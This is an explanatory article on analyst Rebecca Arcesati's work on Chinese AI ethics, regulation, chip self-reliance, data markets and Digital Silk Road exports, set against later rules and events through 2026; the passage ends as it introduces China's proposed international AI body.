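# Rebecca Arcesati on Chinese AI governance and technology policy

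## Her 2021 report on AI ethics in China, and the rules that followed

Rebecca Arcesati is an analyst of Chinese technology policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a Berlin-based think tank. According to ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, she co-leads the institute's Science, Technology and Innovation program from its Brussels office. Her research covers China's digital and innovation policy, its AI and data strategies, Europe's innovation ties with China, and technology competition between China and the United States. She holds a master of laws in China studies from Peking University and previously helped Italian start-ups expand in China.

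Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, set up MERICS in 2013 and remains its main funder. Some projects also receive government money. The German Federal Foreign Office, for example, backed *Fragmenting Cyberspace* (2023), a study of the Chinese internet by von Carnap, Hmaidi and colleagues, including Arcesati. MERICS states in the study that it accepts no funding from anyone who seeks to control its findings. Beijing sanctioned the institute in March 2021 as part of its retaliation for EU sanctions over the treatment of the mostly Muslim Uighur minority in Xinjiang. Euronews (2023) still described MERICS as sanctioned more than two years later.

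MERICS published Arcesati's report on AI ethics, *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, on June 24, 2021, three months after the sanctions that blacklisted the institute. MERICS's *Digital China* page lists her as the only author. The report was probably not planned as a reply to the sanctions, because she had collected most of her material before them. The access dates in her notes fall mainly between September 2020 and January 2021.

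By 2021, many companies, governments and professional associations around the world, including Chinese ones, had published ethical principles on the role of AI systems in society, their risks and how to control them. Arcesati asked whether the Chinese principles changed anything. She argued that they were more than propaganda, since ministries, companies, scholars and the public all had some influence on how China governs AI. But she found a large gap between the principles and the laws, standards and company practices needed to carry them out. She thought other countries had this gap too, but that it was wider in China because the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) counts on AI for a way of governing that puts state control and political security above individual rights.

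She worked from Chinese policy papers, the ethics codes of companies such as Baidu and Tencent, and a review of articles published since 2017 in the largest database of Chinese academic journals. For surveillance, she relied mostly on foreign investigations, many by IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, and the *New York Times*. She cites no interviews of her own. The report is therefore strong on what Chinese institutions had declared and what some companies had built, but weaker on why regulators acted when they did.

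### The regulators and the three documents of 2019

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set the timetable that later policy follows. It called for a first system of AI laws, ethical norms and security assessments by 2025, and a comprehensive one by 2030. The Ministry of Science and Technology took the lead on ethics. Throughout her notes, Arcesati cites white papers from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Technical standards come from bodies such as the Chinese Electronics Standards Institute and TC260, a national committee for cybersecurity standards, which circulated a draft standard on facial recognition data in 2021. The 2021 report barely mentions the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet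 regulator that went on to write most of the binding rules.

Arcesati treated three documents from 2019 as the foundation of Chinese AI ethics.

- The Beijing AI Principles are 15 principles on the research, use and governance of AI. Universities and companies drew them up under the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute with backing from the science ministry and the city government.
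- The Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI came from the science ministry itself, and Arcesati called them the most official statement of China's position. Its eight principles cover fairness, privacy, inclusion, harmony between humans and machines, systems that are safe and can be controlled, responsibility shared among those involved, cooperation across borders, and rules that can adapt quickly.
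- The Joint Pledge on AI Industry Self-Discipline is a promise by industry to regulate itself. An alliance of universities and tech firms drafted it, with the industry ministry's think tank in the lead.

Nesta, a British innovation foundation, had concluded in 2020 that Chinese and international principles are mostly alike. Arcesati agreed that the science ministry's text closely resembles EU guidelines in places, but she argued that similar terms have different meanings. She wrote that the Governance Principles do not endorse liberal democratic values when they mention human rights, and that "societal security" implies stability as the Party defines it. Controllability (可控) is also ambiguous, since in Chinese policy it can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

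A 2022 literature review by Junhua Zhu gives Nesta some support on scholars' views. Zhu found that Chinese academics' worries about the near-term effects of AI largely match those in international guidelines, and that they tend to prefer binding regulation to voluntary codes. This fits Arcesati's account of the universities. She described some scholars as having a real interest in the subject rather than being mouthpieces, including Zeng Yi, who helped draft several of the founding documents, and Guo Rui, who urged companies to set up ethics committees. But academics and ministries can interpret the same word differently, and only a ministry's interpretation is binding.

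### Companies, courts and a face-swapping app

A company's actions are a better test of its ethics code than the wording. Baidu, Tencent and the facial recognition company Megvii had all issued principles. Megvii went further than most by creating an AI ethics committee, meant to advise the board based on internal investigations and a whistleblowing procedure. One foreigner whom Megvii listed as a member said he had never joined. Arcesati could not establish whether the committee had changed anything at the company, and she found few other firms with any internal procedure.

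Her evidence that the public matters is more encouraging, though it should be read with caution. In 2019 a visitor sued a Hangzhou wildlife park for using facial recognition at its entrance, and won. The case set off a long online argument about collecting facial data, and other lawsuits followed. In a 2019 survey, more than 70 percent of respondents worried about privacy violations from facial recognition. China's new Civil Code and personal information rules then tightened the limits on collecting biometric data, which Arcesati thought was "no coincidence".

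The other case is ZAO, an app that let users put their faces into short film clips. It became hugely popular in August 2019 and almost immediately drew outrage over privacy and copyright. Regulators ordered its parent company to take corrective action, and the messaging service WeChat restricted access to it. Within months, the authorities issued rules that required online services to review and label audio and video produced with deep learning and banned using the technology to make fake news.

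In both cases Arcesati shows that regulation followed public anger. It is harder to know from the outside whether the anger caused it, since the Chinese government had its own reasons to worry about convincing fake videos. In 2021 she wrote that the labelling rules were "apparently" a reaction to ZAO. *China Is Blazing a Trail in Regulating Generative AI* (2023), by Arcesati and Chang, makes the same claim without the qualifier. The influence she claims for the public is plausible, but she also says it is firmly limited, as the personal data rules restrain companies and leave the state almost free to use citizens' data for policing.

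### Healthcare, self-driving cars and the police

Arcesati then looked at three fields to see how far principles had been put into practice. Healthcare was ahead, with about a dozen policies, standards and assessment criteria. Regulators mostly treated medical AI as medical equipment and checked it for safety and data security (healthcare accounted for 60 percent of the data breaches reported in China in 2017 and 2018). This approach leaves out bias, where a system gives systematically worse results for one social group because its training data were flawed or incomplete. It also leaves a gap in ethical review, because tech firms develop most of the systems and the existing medical ethics committees have no authority over those firms. In several provinces and cities, the committees also lacked the technical expertise to review the systems.

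A few fatal accidents in China and abroad had made the safety of self-driving cars a public issue. The state planning agency lowered its earlier market-share targets for autonomous vehicles in February 2020. Baidu, the government's chosen champion in this field, joined ten other companies in a white paper on applying car-safety standards to automated driving, and its security researchers studied attacks that trick the cars' deep-learning models. Ethics in this field had become a matter of engineering, with road-testing rules, technical specifications and a plan for a basic set of standards by 2025.

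The 2017 plan calls for "intelligent monitoring" to strengthen public safety. Arcesati wrote that AI played a big role in policing Xinjiang, where the authorities were holding at least one million Muslims in detention camps. She noted, however, that not every surveillance method there relied on advanced technology and that people still decided whom to designate as a terrorist. She cited reports that linked Megvii, SenseTime, Yitu and CloudWalk to software for tracking minorities, and that described an Alibaba facial recognition tool that could pick out Uighurs in images and videos. Several video surveillance projects around the country required Uighur detection.

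These are the conflicting incentives that her report's title refers to. The firms that publish ethics codes also sell to the police. The camera makers Hikvision and Dahua won surveillance contracts worth over $1 billion in Xinjiang between 2016 and 2018. Megvii had an ethics committee, and one of its executives sat on the seven-member committee that advises the science ministry on AI governance, but the company was also among those linked to minority tracking. When IPVM asked another camera maker, Uniview, about its Uighur-tracking software, the company pointed to its ethics code and ethics panel.

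Arcesati attributed this to the party-state's priorities and companies' incentives, not to plain hypocrisy. The party-state (the CCP and the government it directs) treats stability as the highest collective good and claims to be the only legitimate judge of what the collective needs. On that view, it can consistently protect the majority from harmful AI while using AI against a minority that the Party regards as a terrorist threat. Companies have little power to object, and they stand to gain money, political favor and reputation by going along. This explains the pattern across her three fields better than general insincerity does. Safety principles for cars turn into standards because nobody in the Party or at Baidu gains from a crash, while in policing the customer wants exactly what the principles would forbid.

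She advised Europe to keep working with Chinese researchers and companies on AI, but under strict ethical guidelines and without taking Beijing's language on ethics at face value. She also recommended that European governments set standards with other democracies, use export controls to keep European technology out of abusive systems, and hold Beijing to the non-binding G20 principles it had signed.

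### The binding rules

When the report appeared, China had principles for AI but few laws. Four sets of binding rules followed between 2022 and 2025, so her account can be checked against what the government did next.

The rules on recommendation algorithms, which decide what a user sees in a feed or search result, took effect on March 1, 2022. The rules, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), require platforms to let users switch off personalized recommendations, avoid designing algorithms that lead people into addiction or excessive spending, and protect the pay and rest of workers who get their jobs through an app. Services able to sway public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the government within ten working days of launch. Platforms must also spread "positive energy", the Party's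 term for uplifting and loyal content.

Arcesati seems to have published nothing on these rules when they came out; her 2022 comments for MERICS dealt with data markets and a leak from a Shanghai police database. She discussed the rules in August 2023 in MERICS's *China's censors back down on generative AI*, which The Diplomat credits to her and Vincent Brussee. They called the rules a landmark and wrote that, in the Party's view, algorithms should promote officially approved values instead of enriching powerful corporations. But they did not think censorship was the only motive, and pointed to the clauses on addiction among minors and access for the elderly.

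Research by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, supports her claim that many actors shape Chinese AI policy. Carnegie Endowment (2022) showed that delivery drivers, journalists and academics helped shape the recommendation rules. Carnegie Endowment (2023) traced the terms and requirements of China's first three AI regulations to academics, bureaucrats and journalists, and named information control as a central goal of all three. This is better evidence than Arcesati had in 2021 because it traces particular clauses to their origins. However, one change to the recommendation rules counts against her claim. The draft had barred platforms from attaching "discriminatory or biased user tags" to people. The final version dropped that protection, although fairness is one of the eight principles of 2019, and kept a narrower ban on unfair price differences.

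The second set covers "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-made or AI-altered text, images, audio and video, and took effect on January 10, 2023. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), as archived in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, require providers to verify users' real identities, label content that could mislead the public, and prompt users to get the consent of anyone whose face or voice they edit. They also ban anyone from removing the labels. Arcesati and Chang saw these rules as building on those that followed ZAO. They admired how early Beijing had moved, but added that such speed would be "unthinkable in countries governed by rule of law".

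Arcesati and Chang were writing in April 2023, just after the CAC had published draft rules for generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Under the draft, new products needed a security assessment before launch, providers were responsible for the accuracy of their training data, and output had to reflect "core socialist values". Arcesati and Chang thought some of the rules, such as those on labelling, bias and personal data, might interest European lawmakers. They also questioned how much longer Chinese AI would thrive under a Party obsessed with controlling information.

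That worry did not come true in the final rules, which took effect on August 15, 2023. In their comment that month, Arcesati and Brussee counted these among the most heavily amended regulations in the CAC's history. The final text exempts research and systems that the public cannot use, such as models for medical diagnosis or factory automation. Providers must take adequate measures on training data rather than give the guarantees required in the draft. Public-facing services still face security assessments and algorithm registration. Arcesati and Brussee concluded that the rules did not threaten to kill innovation. They attributed the change to public comments, industry concerns and competition with the United States, whose limits on chip exports had already made work harder for Chinese developers.

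In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that the generative AI rules offer the Chinese public little protection, and that their real function is to inform and coordinate an industry the state wants to help. Arcesati and Brussee had given regulators more credit for tackling harms such as scams and AI-written drug prescriptions. The amendments support Zhang on this point, since they relaxed the duties that would have cost companies the most.

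The labelling rules are the latest of the four. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) reports that the CAC released them on March 14, 2025, together with a mandatory national standard, to implement the labelling duties in the three earlier regulations. Since September 1, 2025, AI-generated content has had to carry both a visible label and a hidden one. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that, to comply, the developer Zhipu AI, for example, now has its chatbot display a notice and add a disclaimer to text that users copy. Arcesati appears to have made no public comment on these rules, though they continue a development that she had traced from ZAO. According to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), the rules go further on paper than their EU and US counterparts because they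 are mandatory, set a measurable technical standard and name a responsible party at every stage. Almost ten months in, AI services were labelling their output, but commercial incentives still influenced how firms behaved.

Part of the gap that Arcesati described in 2021 has closed, and faster than her report suggested it would. It closed for consumer internet services, under a regulator to which she had paid little attention. Carnegie Endowment (2025) helps to explain why. In its account, Chinese AI policy swings between control and growth. During the growth years after 2017, leaders thought of AI as a set of applications, such as computer vision for surveillance, speech recognition and factory automation, and did not foresee what generative models would do. Arcesati's report is also organized by application, with separate chapters on hospitals, cars and policing, and deepfakes are the only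 generative AI in it.

Carnegie's reading also adds to her claim about many actors. Companies had been advising ministries for years, but they got a CAC regulation rewritten on this scale only in 2023, when China was behind on chatbots and short of chips. Such influence probably depends on whether the leadership is more worried about growth or control at the time. It can also be worried about both at once. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that the authorities took down nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in three months while trying to leave room for innovation. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, uses the phrase "managed pluralism", which could also describe what Arcesati saw in 2021, a real debate among many actors within limits that the Party sets.

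The four sets of rules change little about surveillance. They govern online services, so they do not cover a camera system that a company sells to a police bureau. AGORA classes the deep synthesis provisions as applying mainly to the private sector and not to the government. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, is one of the four bodies that issued the recommendation rules.

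## Chips, models and data: can China supply its own AI?

The chip shortage that hampered China's chatbot developers in 2023 came from US export controls. In October 2022 Washington restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the software and machines for making them, and it tightened the limits in each of the next two years. Beijing had long wanted to replace foreign technology with domestic technology, and the controls made this urgent. Arcesati has since written repeatedly about how self-reliant China can become.

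In *China's AI Development Model in an Era of Technological Deglobalization*, a policy brief from May 2024, Arcesati described how Beijing was adapting. The state planning agency had launched a National Integrated Computing Power Network in 2021 to link data centers across the country and shift processing to inland provinces with cheap land and electricity. Peng Cheng Lab, a research institute set up by the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments, was building part of this network with Huawei. Their system pools different kinds of chips, which helps when the best ones are scarce, and lets developers buy computing power much as they buy electricity.

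Beijing also took a "whole-of-nation" approach to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. State labs pooled money, talent and computing power, and in July 2023 the government chose six companies, including Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei, to lead work on national standards for language models. The brief's third element was the search for partners outside the United States, above all in Europe. European investors took part in 3.7 percent of investment deals in Chinese AI companies between 2017 and 2022. The Chinese government funded 60 percent of the joint European-Chinese AI papers that disclosed their funding. Arcesati thought losing foreign capital would hurt China much less than losing access to global research and software.

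Arcesati doubted that rival firms would share their resources, and she warned that local governments might build computing centers wastefully. She was right about the waste. Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi reported in *China's Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that up to 80 percent of newly built computing resources were unused by mid-2025.

That report, which MERICS published in July 2025, is her fullest treatment of the question. The three analysts examined each layer of the AI stack, from chips through machine learning frameworks (software toolkits for building models) to large language models and their applications. They found China weakest in chips, where the state spends most, and strongest in models and applications, where it mostly leaves companies to compete. The state spent most on chips because they were the hardest part to make and the part that Washington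 could cut off, so this comparison can't show whether the money helped.

### Chips

China's national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, had 139 billion yuan in its first phase, 204 billion in its second and 340 billion in a third that the government announced in 2024. One beneficiary was the chipmaker SMIC, which in 2025 was the only Chinese company able to make chips at 7 nanometers, a manufacturing generation several years behind the best (smaller numbers mean newer generations). Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, had access to up to 70 percent of SMIC's capacity, and the other Chinese designers competed for the rest.

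Chang and colleagues concluded that China could design good AI chips but could not make enough of them or match Nvidia, the US company that leads the world market. Huawei's Ascend 910B roughly equaled Nvidia's A100, by then an old chip, in specifications, and the newer 910C combined two 910Bs in one package. But Huawei's chips crashed often, and most developers had written their models for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which made switching difficult. DeepSeek, the Hangzhou start-up behind China's best-known models, considered the 910C inadequate for training. In 2024, Nvidia's sales in China included more than a million H20s, the most advanced AI chip that US rules still allowed there, while Huawei sold 200,000 AI chips at lower prices.

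China relied on foreign suppliers throughout the chip production process. Chinese designers used Western design software and chip architecture from the British company Arm. SMIC needed foreign lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Before controls took effect, Huawei had reportedly stockpiled South Korean high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

Sales have since turned around. Tom's Hardware reported in *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* that Chinese suppliers held 41 percent of the country's AI server market in 2025. Its article *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market collapsed.

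Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. It also expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030. *2026 China AI Chip Industry*, published by the market research firm TrendForce in June 2026, describes China's access to advanced manufacturing, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging as severely constrained. Chang and colleagues had named the same bottlenecks a year earlier.

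The research firm SemiAnalysis is more hopeful about manufacturing. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, it conservatively estimates that SMIC's advanced capacity will grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if Huawei got all of it. These figures cover only the processors, so they don't really contradict Epoch AI, which thinks memory is what limits Huawei in the near term. So the 2025 verdict on chips still holds. Huawei has taken over much of its home market, but probably more because Nvidia could hardly sell there than because Huawei had caught up.

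### Frameworks and models

PyTorch and TensorFlow, both American in origin, are the leading frameworks worldwide, and Chinese developers prefer them too. Baidu's PaddlePaddle, released in 2016, has found a fair number of users in Chinese industry. Huawei's MindSpore had not caught on by 2025. Chang and colleagues searched Gitee, the Chinese code-sharing site to which Huawei had moved the project, and got 684 results for MindSpore but more than 10,000 for each of the American frameworks. Search counts are a crude measure, but a search on Gitee should, if anything, have favored MindSpore.

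This dependence looks less dangerous than the one on chips. Both American frameworks are open source, and Chang and colleagues thought Washington probably could not cut off access to them. But Chang and colleagues later count frameworks, along with chips, among the layers where Chinese firms are most vulnerable, which is not quite consistent. Huawei has prepared for either case by developing MindSpore and adding support for its own chips to PyTorch.

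Chang and colleagues judged China "quite self-sufficient" in large language models. In March 2025, five of the top 20 models on Chatbot Arena were Chinese, and DeepSeek's R1 came sixth. In that ranking, volunteers compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. On SuperCLUE, a set of tests in Chinese, only an OpenAI model beat R1. Local governments provided most of the direct state help, giving start-ups vouchers for 20 to 50 percent of their computing costs. Chinese developers also had little foreign competition at home because Chinese and US rules kept Western models out.

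Money and talent were not the main problem either. US venture investment in China across all sectors fell from $14.4 billion in 2018 to $1.3 billion in 2022, but Chinese AI companies still raised $7.3 billion from all investors in 2024, more than AI companies in any other Asian country. A quarter of the world's elite AI scientists in 2022 had earned their first degree in China.

At this level, Chinese developers depended on foreign open models and, again, on foreign chips. Many leading Chinese models, including those of the start-ups Baichuan and 01.AI, used the architecture of LLaMA, which the US company Meta had released openly. Developers trained their models on Nvidia chips that they had stockpiled, rented through cloud services or in some cases smuggled. Serving a good model to many users was also difficult. When SuperCLUE tested 18 platforms offering R1 in China in February 2025, many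 answers came slowly, broke off or never arrived, and two US companies performed best.

By mid-2026 China relied less on other countries' open models. MERICS's *China's AI competition strategy*, which quotes Wendy Chang, reports that the seven best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were all Chinese. Since late 2025 users of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, have downloaded more Chinese models than American ones. Foreign developers now build on Chinese models, though this depends on Beijing continuing to let companies release them. But MERICS described most of these models as decent and cheap to run rather than cutting-edge. DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, cost users a small fraction of what its North American competitors charged. So China can supply itself with useful models, but it has not caught up with the best closed models from the United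 States.

### DeepSeek and the export controls

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it said it had trained the model on only about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, which are less powerful than Nvidia's best chips. Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in a day, and people began to ask whether the export controls worked. In MERICS's *DeepSeek + US China policy under Trump + Real estate*, a briefing from the same month, Arcesati said the breakthrough was "not a lesson on the failure of export controls". She argued that controls take a while to have an effect, and that Chinese companies had been able to stockpile Nvidia chips before October 2023, when Washington extended the limits to more types of chip. The H800 was legal to sell to China until then. She did think R1 raised the question of whether Silicon Valley's expensive approach to frontier models (those among the most capable) was sustainable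 or even necessary.

The EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), by contrast, wrote that R1 raised doubts about the effectiveness of the US strategy, because DeepSeek had made up for scarce computing power with more efficient methods. It argued that restrictions may slow a country down but can also push developers to be inventive. Yet it conceded that DeepSeek could not have succeeded without US research and Nvidia chips, and expected Chinese chipmakers to struggle against US ones for years. The institute and Arcesati agree on most of the facts but differ on how far efficiency can replace chips over time.

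Later models can help settle this. If the institute is right, Chinese developers should stay close to the frontier as their stockpiles age, using Chinese chips or foreign ones they can buy legally. If Arcesati is right, they should fall further behind or make great efforts to get restricted chips. Whether US companies use the same efficient methods also matters, because a company with both those methods and more chips should keep its lead.

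The evidence up to the end of 2026 mostly favors Arcesati. Chinese developers have gone to great lengths to get restricted Nvidia chips. Nanos, Patel and Sherman write in *No Red Flags* (2026) that restricted chips with a combined power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, and that public trade data for 2026 alone point to at least $11 billion worth. Part of this is inference. China's customs records show 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there, but China counts goods by where they were made, and the customs category includes ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues identify the AI servers by their price, since few others cost around $400,000.

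Chinese companies also rented restricted chips in data centers abroad, which US rules allowed until November 2026. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule against using such rentals to evade the controls. Data centers now need a license to use advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licenses to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-owned operators.

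Companies that go to this much trouble for Nvidia chips evidently still need them. But with leaks on this scale, nobody has yet seen what well-enforced controls would do. Rhodium Group, a research firm, modeled this in *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) and estimates that strict enforcement would double the US lead in 2027, from 6 to 12 times the computing power available to Chinese firms. By 2030 the lead could be 17 times or only 5, depending on how fast China expands its own chip production.

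The limits on chipmaking equipment may be the clearest case of controls taking effect slowly. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that these limits have kept SMIC stuck at 7 nanometers and that the controls should stay. Even on generous assumptions about Huawei's output, the article projects that Huawei's total computing power will fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. This projected decline is the kind of delayed effect that Arcesati had in mind.

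### The 15th Five-Year Plan

In February 2026, shortly before China's legislature was due to adopt the 15th Five-Year Plan, Arcesati wrote in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that she expected AI Plus to set the tone for it. AI Plus is the August 2025 plan to spread AI through the economy, public services and science. It calls for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Arcesati read these figures as signals from the leadership to officials and firms about where to put their effort. If so, the policy should not be judged by whether China reaches 70 percent on time.

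Arcesati expected massive support for chips, and cited a Bloomberg report that the government planned up to 500 billion yuan in additional subsidies, well above the 340 billion yuan of the Big Fund's third phase. The Trump administration had just cleared Nvidia's H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, for sale to vetted Chinese customers. Some in the United States argue that such sales keep China dependent on Nvidia. Arcesati disagreed, arguing that self-reliance remained Beijing's top goal. She saw a "careful mix-and-match strategy" emerging, in which China would allow a controlled number of foreign chips for demanding tasks while Huawei and others gradually caught up and won customers.

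Arcesati was right about Beijing's priorities, but the mix of domestic and foreign chips has been less orderly than she suggested. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* describes H200 shipments stuck in customs because of contradictory demands. The division of labor is roughly as she described, with Huawei aiming its chips at inference (running trained models) and Nvidia's chips remaining more advanced. But much of the foreign computing power seems to have come from smuggling and rented data centers rather than licensed sales.

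Chinese chipmakers may also improve for reasons other than subsidies. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (August 2026) argues that a protected home market and vast production capacity give Chinese firms the sales they need to cut costs and pay for research, and that no single Western market can offer the same.

Arcesati was more skeptical about the benefits of spreading AI. Local governments short of cash were rushing to join AI Plus, and many Chinese AI companies were struggling to make a profit. She proposed judging the effort by productivity per worker in each industry, not by how many robots companies had installed. This is a sensible test for a policy that rewards adoption, because a factory can buy robots to please officials without producing any more. But the test is slow, and productivity can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Counting robots would also not show how much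 of the technology is foreign. *Embodied AI*, an April 2026 MERICS report that Arcesati co-wrote, found that China's humanoid robot makers still depended on Nvidia's AI chips and software, although they were quickly switching to Chinese suppliers for other hardware.

### Data

China has more internet users than any other country, but Chang and colleagues found that its AI developers were short of good training data. One of Beijing's remedies is to have companies and government bodies trade data on official exchanges. In November 2024 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published Arcesati's *Data Marketplaces and Governance: Lessons from China*, which MERICS lists under her name. It appears to have developed from a conference draft she wrote with CIGI's Alex He a year earlier.

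In their draft paper *Better Governance to Unleash the Value of Data*, He and Arcesati (2023) described China's early data exchanges, which opened from 2014 on, as "empty shells" that few companies wanted to use. A second generation opened in Beijing, Shanghai and other big cities from 2021, with clearer rules and more government guidance. Chinese law still did not settle who owns data, so policymakers were moving toward separate rights to process, use and sell it. Some exchanges brought in outside firms to certify buyers and sellers and check that products complied with privacy law. But the state controlled most exchanges, and most active traders were state-owned or had close government ties. He and Arcesati concluded that the role of the market was "yet to be determined".

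Data trading has grown since. CTILS's *A Preliminary Discussion on International Rules for Data Trade* counts 39 exchanges with listed products in January 2025, 14 more than a year earlier. It puts expected data trading for 2024 at over 160 billion yuan, of which only about 30 billion went through the exchanges.

Arcesati sees China's rules on sending data abroad as part of the same policy. In *China activates data in the national interest* (2022), she wrote that Beijing treats data as a national asset and wants it to circulate mainly at home, while profiting from cross-border flows "in a very controlled manner". Companies must pass a government security assessment for some transfers abroad. In 2022, regulators fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan for collecting personal data illegally, a year after it listed in New York. Many observers thought the regulators' real fear was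 US access to sensitive data. *China data management*, by Arcesati and Groenewegen-Lau, describes intrusive state control over the data transfers of Chinese and foreign private firms, both within China and across its borders. Such control may also hold back the exchanges, because companies that fear losing control of their data, or breaking a rule by selling it, have good reason to keep it.

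## Technology exports, global AI rules and Xi Jinping's 2026 speech

Chinese companies build many of the networks and government platforms that hold other countries' data, while Beijing tries to control which data leave China. Arcesati has studied these exports as part of the Digital Silk Road, the digital branch of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of infrastructure projects abroad. The exports also matter for AI policy because Beijing increasingly ties the technology it offers poorer countries to its proposals for global AI rules.

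### The Digital Silk Road

Chinese funding for Digital Silk Road projects completed since 2013 came to more than $17 billion, according to an early MERICS database, as summarized on the website of CCAS, an Indian research group. Over $10 billion of this went into e-commerce and mobile payment deals, and at least $7 billion into fiber-optic cables and telecom networks. Smart city and "safe city" projects, the category closest to surveillance and the one that most alarms Western critics, received at least several hundred million dollars. That is a small share of the total, but cameras are cheap, and spending is a poor measure of how they affect the people being watched.

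Most of the money for hardware came from state banks, above all the China Development Bank and the Export-Import Bank of China. The Indian operator Bharti Airtel, for example, received $2.5 billion, partly to buy equipment from Huawei and its rival ZTE. Before the Belt and Road Initiative began, state-owned banks had also given such suppliers cheap credit lines worth $20 to $30 billion. Even when Beijing lent the buyer nothing, these suppliers could often undercut European competitors by up to 30 or 40 percent. MERICS's 2020 comment *The Digital Silk Road is a development issue* notes that Chinese financing of Africa's digital infrastructure in 2015 and 2017 exceeded the combined funds of African governments, multilateral agencies and the G7.

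By about the start of 2022, China had expanded from cables and mobile networks into government software. In *E-government and Covid-19*, Arcesati cites a Chinese white paper's figure of 29 African countries using Chinese "smart government" services. In Cape Verde, the state IT agency used a Huawei cloud to develop more than 150 websites and 77 types of software, covering social security, elections, budgets, schools and hospitals. The Export-Import Bank backed the project with several loans.

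Arcesati warned that such deep access to government networks could let the Chinese state gather intelligence and exert political influence. New Chinese rules increased the risk by requiring technology vendors to report software flaws to the authorities and barring them from disclosing the flaws to entities abroad. She also worried about companies that supplied police in Xinjiang and then sold public services overseas. One was iFlytek, a voice recognition company whose school projects could give it large amounts of data to train its algorithms.

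Her primer gives no case in which Beijing used a foreign government's platform to spy, so the argument is only that it would have the opportunity. The argument is still reasonable, because a country that runs its elections and budgets on one supplier's cloud would find it hard to leave even if it discovered spying.

*What Critics Get Wrong About China's Digital Silk Road* (2026), an article from The Diplomat reposted on QOSHE, calls the standard Western criticism incomplete and argues that the Digital Silk Road thrives largely because recipient governments find it attractive. Arcesati accepts much of this. She wrote that China often provides technology and finance that developing countries badly need, and that its competition with Europe will depend on whose projects meet local needs. The disagreement is over how much a government's choice proves. Choosing a Chinese network is good evidence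 about its price and quality but poor evidence about surveillance, because the government that buys the cameras and the citizens they film want different things.

Satellite internet is the most recent example. MERICS's *Orbital geopolitics* (February 2026), by Junusova, Arcesati and Hmaidi, describes two state-led projects, SpaceSail and Guowang, that together aim to put 27,992 broadband satellites into low orbit by 2030. The Chinese military wants its own network partly because it saw how much Ukraine gained from Starlink, the satellite service run by the US company SpaceX. State funding is widespread in the sector. In the paper's sample of 100 Chinese space companies, only 24 percent disclosed no state-linked funding.

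Progress has been slow. SpaceSail planned to have about 650 satellites in orbit by the end of 2025 but had just over 100. To keep their full rights to radio spectrum, both projects must have a tenth of their planned satellites in orbit by the end of 2026, a target the three analysts called impossible. The main obstacle is that China lacks a reusable rocket. Launching a kilogram costs about $21,000 in China, at least seven times what SpaceX pays.

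SpaceSail was nevertheless already working with six countries, including Brazil and Pakistan, and planned to serve at least 30 more. Junusova and colleagues expect many developing countries to choose it if they have no affordable alternative, especially if it fits into the mobile networks Chinese companies have built there. SpaceSail could bring more people online, but it would also tie those countries to infrastructure that the Chinese state controls and its military can use. The forecast depends on a working rocket, so that dependence is still a future risk, whereas Huawei already has a position in African telecoms.

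### The World AI Cooperation Organization

AI has become part of the same export drive. DFRLab (2026), a research group at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, describes the Digital Silk Road as a central channel for Beijing's dealings with developing countries on digital infrastructure and, increasingly, AI.

When Arcesati published her report on AI ethics in 2021, China still had a limited role in international AI bodies. It had signed the G20's principles and led work on AI in education at UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. In 2023 Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative. *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), by CISS, a center at Tsinghua University, calls the initiative the normative foundation of China's approach. China then won consensus at the UN General Assembly for a resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. Simon recounts in *Why China's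 AI initiative is critically important* (2025) that Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international body for AI in July 2025.

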